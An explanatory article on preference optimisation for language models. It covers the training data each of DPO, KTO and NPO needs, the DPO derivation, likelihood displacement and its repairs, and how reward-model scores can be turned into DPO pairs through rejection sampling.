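# DPO, KTO and NPO: the training data each needs and how scored samples can replace human preference labels

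## Preference labels, reward scores and the model being trained

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, after pretraining on a large body of text and usually after training on good answers to imitate. Developers collect judgements about a model's answers, such as "this answer is better than that one", and adjust the model to produce more of what the judges liked and less of what they disliked. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and negative preference optimisation (NPO) are three ways to do this. Each is a loss function, a formula that computes a number from the model's current behaviour on some training examples. Training then adjusts the model to lower that number. The three methods differ mainly in the examples they need. DPO takes two answers to the same prompt with one marked better, KTO takes single answers marked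 good or bad, and NPO takes only answers to avoid.

The judgements can come from people or from a scorer, which is anything that automatically gives an answer a number. A scorer may be a reward model (a network trained to predict preferences), a language model acting as a judge, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

### The probability of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer of $T$ tokens and $\pi$ for the model,

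$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

Such products shrink quickly. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about two in ten billion. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here about −22.3). Small changes also compound. If training raises each token's probability from 0.80 to 0.82, the whole answer becomes almost twelve times as probable.

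DPO, KTO and NPO all measure such changes against a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this training stage. The *log-ratio* of an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The subscript $\theta$ denotes the policy's adjustable parameters. At the start of training the two models are normally identical, so every log-ratio is zero. The log-ratio is positive if the answer has become more likely since then and negative if it has become less likely. In the 100-token example, it is about 2.5.

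### Imitation and comparison

The simplest way to change these probabilities is supervised fine-tuning. It uses prompts paired with good answers, and training raises the probability of each answer by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The loss covers only the answer's tokens, so the model uses the prompt as context but does not learn to predict it (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of the effect. When asked for the capital of France, a pretrained model may continue with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned model replies that it is Paris. The fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model for the next stage.

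Imitation training can only raise the probability of answers in the data, so a dataset of good answers contains no direct signal that some other answer is worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why this matters with a misconception that half of all people hold. A useful model should be able to describe the misconception, but it should not assert it as true in half of its replies on the subject.

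The other limit is that somebody has to write the good answers, and judging answers is usually less work. Rafailov and colleagues say that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Lambert says that people and AI models alike find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, and gives this as a core intuition for why preference data works so well. The idea predates its use in chatbots: *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) dropped the usual assumption that the environment supplies a reward, and instead had a human overseer compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour. For some tasks, such as controlling simulated bodies with many joints and a non-human shape, there was hardly an alternative. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that people find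 it hard to steer such bodies themselves and hard to grade their individual movements.

Human preference data is still expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around half a million dollars, and reports that many teams new to the field use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. The labels also only rank one answer above another, and both answers may be wrong.

### From comparisons to scores

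Suppose a model has produced four answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?". Answer A explains the scattering of sunlight correctly and clearly, B is correct but cluttered, C is vague, and D claims that the sky reflects the sea. A scorer gives them these numbers:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 |
| D | −1.2 |

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such scores with comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one answer winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward or score, then

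$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For A against D the difference is 3.2, and $\sigma(3.2)$ is about 0.96. For A against B the difference is 1.0, which gives about 0.73. If the scores are right and the model holds, then, a judge would pick the cluttered answer over the clear one roughly 27 times in 100.

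A *reward model* comes from running this reasoning backwards. The comparisons are known and the scores are not, so developers look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The usual construction takes a language model and adds a small final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and answer together. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

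averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\phi$ the parameters of the reward model. With the scores above, a judge's choice of A over D costs a loss of only 0.04. The opposite choice would cost 3.24 and would pull the two scores strongly towards each other. Although training uses pairs, the finished model scores each answer separately, as Xiao and Zhu point out, and this is what makes it useful as a scorer: it can grade new answers that no person has compared.

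The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all four scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues show more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Zero is therefore not a natural boundary between good and bad answers, and a 2.0 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 2.0 on another. Developers can centre the scores by convention, but the comparisons do not determine where zero falls.

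The Bradley-Terry model also simplifies how people choose, because it gives each answer to a prompt a single score. If half the judges want a short explanation and half want a long one, the fitted scores come out nearly equal, just as they would if nobody cared about length. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that methods which assume uniform preferences often skew a model towards the majority of annotators. Lambert considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

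### Reward minus a penalty for drift

Training the policy only to maximize the reward model's score causes problems. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and an unconstrained policy can move away from such answers. Rafailov and colleagues add that the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *KTO* that maximizing reward alone can also come at the expense of grammatical text.

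The standard remedy is a penalty on the distance between the policy and the reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This is the average log-ratio over answers drawn from the policy itself. It is zero when the two models agree completely and positive otherwise, even though the log-ratios of individual answers can be negative. The training objective is then to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence:

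$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The developer chooses *beta* ($\beta$), a positive number. The smaller beta is, the further the policy can move from the reference model to increase its reward.

The four answers can illustrate the trade-off if we assume, unrealistically, that the model can give no others and that the reference model gives each a probability of one quarter. The table compares three possible policies: one that matches the reference model, one that favours the better answers (A 60%, B 25%, C 10%, D 5%), and one that always answers A.

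| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective, beta 0.1 | Objective, beta 1 | Objective, beta 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as reference | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leans towards A | 1.41 | 0.35 | 1.37 | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| Always A | 2.00 | 1.39 | 1.86 | 0.61 | −2.16 |

With the same scores, the policy that always answers A ranks first of these three when beta is 0.1, the leaning policy ranks first when beta is 1, and the unchanged policy ranks first when beta is 3.

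A real model has too many possible answers to list, so training has to sample them. Developers have usually done this with reinforcement learning, in particular an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. The whole sequence, from human comparisons through the reward model to PPO, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Xiao and Zhu count four models in it, including one that PPO trains to predict future reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the procedure as slow, largely because of the sampling, and often unstable.

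DPO, KTO and NPO replace that loop with a loss on stored answers. They keep the reference model and beta but need no separate reward model during training. This simpler setup does not necessarily produce a better model. Lambert observes that methods based on reinforcement learning continue to outperform the simpler alternatives.

### Four forms of data

A *pair* consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. It records which answer was preferred, but not by how much, so "A over B" and "A over D" look alike in the dataset even though their Bradley-Terry probabilities are 0.73 and 0.96. Some projects ask annotators how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points. According to Lambert, an early project that used eight points still reduced the ratings to better or worse before training its reward model.

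A *single mark* labels one answer as desirable or undesirable, without pairing it with another answer. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies produce this kind of data. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that it is more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. However, the judge needs a standard for what counts as good enough, which a comparison does not require.

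A *negative example* contains an answer to avoid but no better answer to replace it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses these examples to make a model forget specific training data, such as private information or copyrighted text, where the unwanted answer is known but a good substitute may not exist.

A *numerical score* carries the most detail. The four scores for the sky question give the full order and the size of every gap, and a developer can derive pairs, marks or negative examples from them. Recovering scores from those labels is harder, because one pair shows only which of two scores is higher. But scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no built-in boundary between good and bad, so a developer who wants marks needs a cut-off from another source.

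From the four answers, DPO would need at least one pair, such as A as the chosen answer and D as the rejected one. KTO would need a good or bad mark on each answer it uses. Marking A and B good and C and D bad would put the cut-off somewhere between 0.2 and 1.0. NPO would need only the answers to avoid, perhaps D alone.

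## DPO: learning from pairs of answers

DPO replaces the two stages of RLHF, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, with one loss on pairs of answers. The objective of the second stage, average reward minus beta times the KL divergence, has an exact solution that gives the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this solution to get the reward that would make a given policy the best one, and then looked for the policy whose reward fits the comparisons.

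### From the reward objective to the loss

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so the objective is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the reward minus beta times the log-ratio. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - r/\beta\big],$$

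where every term refers to the same prompt and answer. The last two terms combine into one logarithm, because $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$. What is subtracted is then the logarithm of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. These products are positive but do not generally add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

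$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

We now minimise $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $\log Z(x)$, and the divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

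With equal reference probabilities and beta at 1, this gives the four answers about the sky probabilities of 63.5% for A, 23.4% for B, 10.5% for C and 2.6% for D. The objective is 1.07, slightly above the 1.06 of the policy that leaned towards A.

With a real model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since the sum runs over every possible answer. But the formula can still be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

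The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. In the example it is 1.07, and adding A's log-ratio of 0.93 gives A's score of 2.0. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels for two answers to the same prompt. A and D have log-ratios of 0.93 and −2.27, and the difference of 3.2 equals the difference between their scores.

What remains is a formula for preferences that contains only the policy and the reference model. The trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ now takes the place of $\pi^*$, and beta times its log-ratio is the *implicit reward*:

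$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Putting implicit rewards where the reward model's loss has scores gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The average runs over the pairs in the dataset, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin.

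Both answers must belong to the same prompt for the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms to cancel. With two prompts, the difference would contain an extra, unknown term, $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$. Suppose that every possible answer to a second prompt scores 2.0. The best policy then matches the reference policy on that prompt, so every log-ratio is zero. Answer A on the sky prompt also scores 2.0, but its log-ratio is 0.93. Comparing implicit rewards would therefore rank A above an answer with the same score.

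Leaving out $Z(x)$ does not restrict which preferences DPO can represent. Rafailov and colleagues group reward functions into classes whose members differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and so imply the same preferences. They show that all members of a class also have the same best policy, because the extra amount disappears in the rescaling. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, each class contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the one for which $Z(x)$ equals one. For the sky answers, subtracting 1.07 from every score gives this member's scores, which are 0.93, −0.07, −0.87 and −2.27. DPO does learn a reward model, which is the language model itself, a point that Lambert says people often misunderstand.

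### What one training step does

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters alters the loss fastest. For DPO it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A step against this gradient combines two pushes, one raising the chosen answer's probability and one lowering the rejected answer's. The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, weights each pair by the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected answer would be preferred. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when all log-ratios are zero. It falls to 0.05 for a pair ranked correctly by a margin of 3 and rises to 0.95 for a pair ranked wrongly by the same margin, so training concentrates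 on pairs the policy still ranks wrongly.

The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. On a summarisation task, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when".

### The original tests

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they tested it on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. Two tasks used human preferences, and the third used scores from a sentiment classifier instead. In that third task, a small model (GPT-2-large) was trained to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, scored them with the classifier and made all six possible pairs from each set of four.

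The classifier defined the true reward, so reward could be plotted against distance from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance, higher even than a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores.

The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts and existing human comparisons of summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, with each method at its best sampling setting. In about 270 direct comparisons, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions asked for concise summaries, and 47% when they did not. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

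The dialogue test used Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and a dataset of 170,000 conversations with human preference labels. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers improved on the preferred answers in the dataset. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The researchers used this best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO because they could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model. The test therefore provides little evidence about how DPO compares with a well-tuned PPO.

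### Both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the two log-ratios only through their difference. With beta at 0.1, the following two outcomes are equally good:

| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +1 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Both fall | −5 | −8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

In the middle row, the chosen answer has become 2.7 times as likely as before. In the last row, it has become about 148 times less likely, but the loss is the same because the rejected answer has become about 3,000 times less likely. Both answers lost probability in the last row, and that probability must have gone to other answers, which do not appear in the loss.

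DPO training can lower the average log-probability of the chosen answers even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same drop in log-probability on test data, so the effect is not confined to the training examples.

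DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, even though its gradient includes a push that raises that answer's probability. The same parameters produce both answers, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the chosen one. Razin and colleagues isolated the effect by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", using a single prompt and one-token answers in each run. Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

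The paper's explanation is based on the vectors inside the model. The model turns the text so far into a vector, and every token in the vocabulary also has a vector. The more closely a token's vector aligns with the text's, the more likely that token is to come next. A DPO step moves the text vector along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, the subtraction cancels much of what they share. The remaining direction may align more closely with some third token's vector than with the vector for "No".

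For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer, the score is

$$\langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. The higher the score, the more the chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets they rose. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the outcome.

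Displacement did the most damage in a safety experiment, where training meant only to increase refusals greatly reduced them. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, sampled two answers to each request, and marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the winner. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

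*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in DPO's derivation, separate from the problem of similar answers. The KL penalty in the original objective covers every possible answer, but the paper proves that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Under that weaker objective, if some unseen answer has at least as high a reward as the answers in the data, the best policy gives each answer in the data at most 37% of its reference probability. This does not prove that DPO training will end at such a policy, but minimising the loss does not rule it out.

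The lost probability may also spread unevenly. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO shifts probability from most answers to the one that was already most likely.

### Is the fall a fault?

*From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up that shares authors with the original DPO paper, argues that part of the fall is expected. The average log-ratio over answers drawn from the reference model equals minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often build the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The chosen answers then resemble its typical output, so their log-ratios should fall on average. In a test on Reddit summaries, the chosen answers' implicit rewards fell after such fine-tuning but stayed above zero without it. *Suan*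 (2026), on safety training, instead calls the fall a structural artefact of the gradient.

The identity cannot fully explain displacement, since Razin and colleagues also observed it in models that had not been fine-tuned. It also doesn't show where the probability goes, which determines whether the fall does harm.

A more practical defence of letting the likelihood of chosen answers fall is that keeping it high does not reliably make a model better. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses, then used a reward model to compare their answers with those of other chatbots. Making the better answers more likely did not consistently raise a model's win rate, and models with very large gaps in likelihood between better and worse answers tended to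 perform worse. A slightly lower likelihood tended to make the output more varied and to help on new prompts. Shi, Land and colleagues suggest watching how widely probability is spread over the ten most likely next tokens, and treating a shrinking spread as a sign that the likelihood has fallen too far.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli et al., 2026) offers a reason why a model can improve while its chosen answers become less likely. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so one token with a large drop can outweigh hundreds that have hardly changed. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-ratios had changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the one that fell most in each answer had typically dropped by about 10.

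Prolonged DPO training can make a model worse than it was at the start. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with DPO and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model. The trained model won 51.8% of the comparisons after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. The experiment used one model, one dataset and a very low beta of 0.01, so the exact figures may not carry over. A moderate fall in the probability of chosen answers seems tolerable in ordinary training, but it becomes dangerous when the paired answers are nearly alike or training goes on for long.

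### Repairs

The most direct repair is to add an imitation term, which makes the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, where $\alpha$ sets the term's strength. Shi and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron used a version of this loss. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that the term is hard to tune. The DPO term's push on the chosen answer is never stronger than $\beta$ and weakens as the margin grows, while the imitation term's push stays constant. With the common settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the imitation term pushes at least ten times as hard as the DPO term.

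DPO-Positive (DPOP), a variant of DPO, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer has become less likely than under the reference model. It subtracts $\lambda \max(0, -\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ from the margin, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. With $\lambda = 1$ and the log-ratios −5 and −8 from the table, the margin drops from 0.3 to −0.2 and the loss rises from 0.55 to 0.80, so DPOP no longer treats the two outcomes as equal. Cho and colleagues argue that the loss can still approach its minimum if training just drives the rejected answer's probability towards zero.

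Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. The mixture cannot reach zero, which limits how much suppressing the rejected answer can lower the loss. The policy has weight $\lambda$ in the mixture. If the loss on a single pair falls at every step, the chosen answer keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability.

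Pipano and colleagues change the distance measure instead. In their loss, SquaredPO, an answer's effective beta grows as the answer becomes less likely, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model. In the summary test above, summaries from the SquaredPO model won 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0% of comparisons after one, two and four passes. SquaredPO prevented the decline but hardly improved on the starting model, and DPO did slightly better after one pass.

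*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) drops the reference model. It combines an imitation term with a penalty that stops the tokens of rejected answers from becoming extremely improbable, and reports better results than DPO on two chat benchmarks with models of three to four billion parameters.

Im and colleagues propose N-DPO, which penalises any change in the combined probability of the two answers, after adjusting for length. This lets the policy move probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one but discourages moving it elsewhere. They compared several fixes on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The comparison also included SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model because its reward is the length-adjusted probability of an answer. The table gives length-corrected win rates, in per cent, against GPT-4's answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, as judged by a language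 model.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO with imitation term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| DPOP | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |
| SimPO | 26.3 | 26.7 | 5.2 |

Plain DPO beat both DPOP and the version with the imitation term on all three models. The imitation version's collapse on Llama may come from the tuning problem that Cho and colleagues describe, since other developers have used such a term successfully. However, DPO lowered average scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests by 1.6 to 3.3 points. N-DPO lowered them by only one point on Mistral and raised them on the other two models. SimPO did best on two models in the table but worse than DPO on the third.

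These comparisons from 2025 and 2026 test DPO against its variants. On the older question of how DPO compares with reinforcement learning, Cho and colleagues cite three 2024 studies in which DPO models often performed worse than models trained with conventional RLHF. These results agree with Lambert's judgement but not with the original 2023 tests.

Improving the data is an alternative to changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than training on the full dataset with an added imitation term did. Discarding 95% of the pairs is a major drawback, and some later work tries to keep them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) presents MixDPO, which trains on the difficult pairs in a planned order instead of removing them, and reports better results than DPOP or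 an imitation term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes using ambiguous pairs only as hints about the direction of improvement, outside the DPO loss.

### What the pairs must supply

DPO does not sample new answers during training, so the dataset has to contain the behaviour that developers want. A pair of poor answers can teach the policy which is worse, but it doesn't show the policy a good one. Razin and colleagues list earlier proofs that DPO learns successfully, and most of these assume either that the data cover the possible answers well enough or that developers collect new answers during training. Coverage also limits the damage from displacement, because probability that leaves the two answers in a pair can go to any answer that the data do not address.

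The reference model should be close to whatever produced the answers. In the standard recipe, developers sample two answers from the reference model for each prompt and have people compare them. Public datasets usually contain other models' answers, so Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the chosen answers first and using the result as the reference model. This reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. According to *From r to Q*, the same fine-tuning makes the chosen answers' log-ratios fall later.

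Finally, the labels should vary when two answers are close in quality, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and the data reflect this, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.0. With a beta of 0.1, that margin corresponds to a difference of 10 between the log-ratios, and training beyond it raises the loss. If every label favours A, as happens with a fixed scorer, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so there is no such stopping point. No set of scores can fit preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, so DPO can only fit them approximately.

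## Making DPO pairs from reward-model scores

To make DPO pairs from scores, developers have to choose which answers to score and which of those to pair. The four answers about the sky allow six pairs, ranging from A over B, whose scores are close, to A over D, whose scores are far apart. With 64 answers, there are 2,016 possible pairs. One procedure, statistical rejection sampling, picks answers that resemble the output of the policy DPO is meant to produce. The simpler and more common procedure pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

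### Statistical rejection sampling

DPO can train on any two answers to the same prompt, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that the source of the answers matters. DPO estimates the best policy $\pi^*$ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy that makes the observed preferences most probable. Liu, Zhao and colleagues reason that because $\pi^*$ is a probability distribution, the right data for estimating it are answers drawn from $\pi^*$. Public datasets and the standard recipe don't supply such answers.

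Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly before training has found it. But $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, so a developer with a reward model can draw answers from the reference model and throw some away. The procedure, called RSO for short, accepts an answer with probability

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

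where $M$ is the largest value that the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ takes for any remaining answer and $r_{\max}$ is the highest remaining score. The ratio and $M$ both contain the factor $1/Z(x)$, so the sum that nobody can compute cancels again. In practice, $r_{\max}$ is the top score among the sampled candidates.

For the answers about the sky, a beta of 0.5 gives these chances:

| Answer | Score | Score minus top score | Chance of acceptance | Chance after A has left the pool |
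|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| B | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.14 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| D | −1.2 | −3.2 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

For each candidate, the procedure draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the candidate if the number is below its acceptance chance. Accepted answers leave the pool and the top score is recalculated, so the procedure can keep accepting answers. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, the first accepted answer is A 86% of the time, B 12%, C 2% and D 0.1%. These are the probabilities of the best policy at this beta. The most likely pair is A and B, two good answers with fairly close scores.

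Beta here reflects how much the developer trusts the scorer. As it approaches zero, the sampler keeps only the top-scoring answer, and when it is very large, the sampler keeps almost every answer. Liu and colleagues tried 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on Reddit summaries and got the best result with 0.5, as measured by the reward model that guided the sampling. Their derivation uses the same beta in the sampling rule and the DPO loss, but in the experiments they set the two separately and used 0.05 in the loss.

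Their reward model compares two answers instead of scoring one, so they compared every candidate with a randomly chosen baseline answer from the model that generated the candidates. If a candidate beats the baseline with probability $p$, its score is $\log(p/(1-p))$. A candidate with an 88% chance of winning scores 2.0.

The main tests used a 770-million-parameter policy and an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. For each prompt, RSO drew 64 candidates, kept 8 and made four pairs from them, which the reward model then labelled. The table shows the percentage of cases in which another language model, PaLM 2-L, preferred the trained policy's output to the text used for fine-tuning. All three rows use the DPO loss.

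| Source of the pairs | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing answers, labelled by people | 67.7 | 24.0 |
| Samples from the fine-tuned model, labelled by the reward model | 69.0 | 39.6 |
| RSO samples, labelled by the reward model | 71.9 | 41.0 |

In dialogue, nearly all of the gain came from replacing the dataset's answers and labels with the model's own samples and the reward model's labels. The rejection step added only 1.4 points there, and 2.8 on summaries. Human raters, shown one output from each of the three policies, also picked RSO's most often, 48% of the time for summaries and 31% for dialogue. But on summaries they chose the policy trained on human labels 21% of the time and the one trained on plain samples 10%, whereas PaLM 2-L preferred the one trained on plain samples to the one trained on human labels.

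Liu and colleagues also questioned discarding 56 of the 64 candidates. They compared two ways of pairing answers. In the first, each answer appears in one pair. In the second, a knockout tournament, the winners of each round are paired with each other, so high-scoring answers appear in more pairs. The win rates are for Reddit summaries, again judged by PaLM 2-L.

| Answers used | Each answer in one pair | Tournament |
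|---|---|---|
| 8 plain samples | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| 64 plain samples | 68.8 | 71.1 |
| 8 kept from 64 by RSO | 71.9 | 71.7 |

Using all 64 answers once hardly helped. Favouring the high-scoring answers did help, whether through rejection sampling or a tournament, and the two methods scored within a point of each other. A difference that small means little, since the first set-up in this table also has a different score, 69.0%, in the main comparison. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from comparing good answers with each other, and an exact match with $\pi^*$ may not be essential. Sampling and ranking took less than 10% of the total training time.

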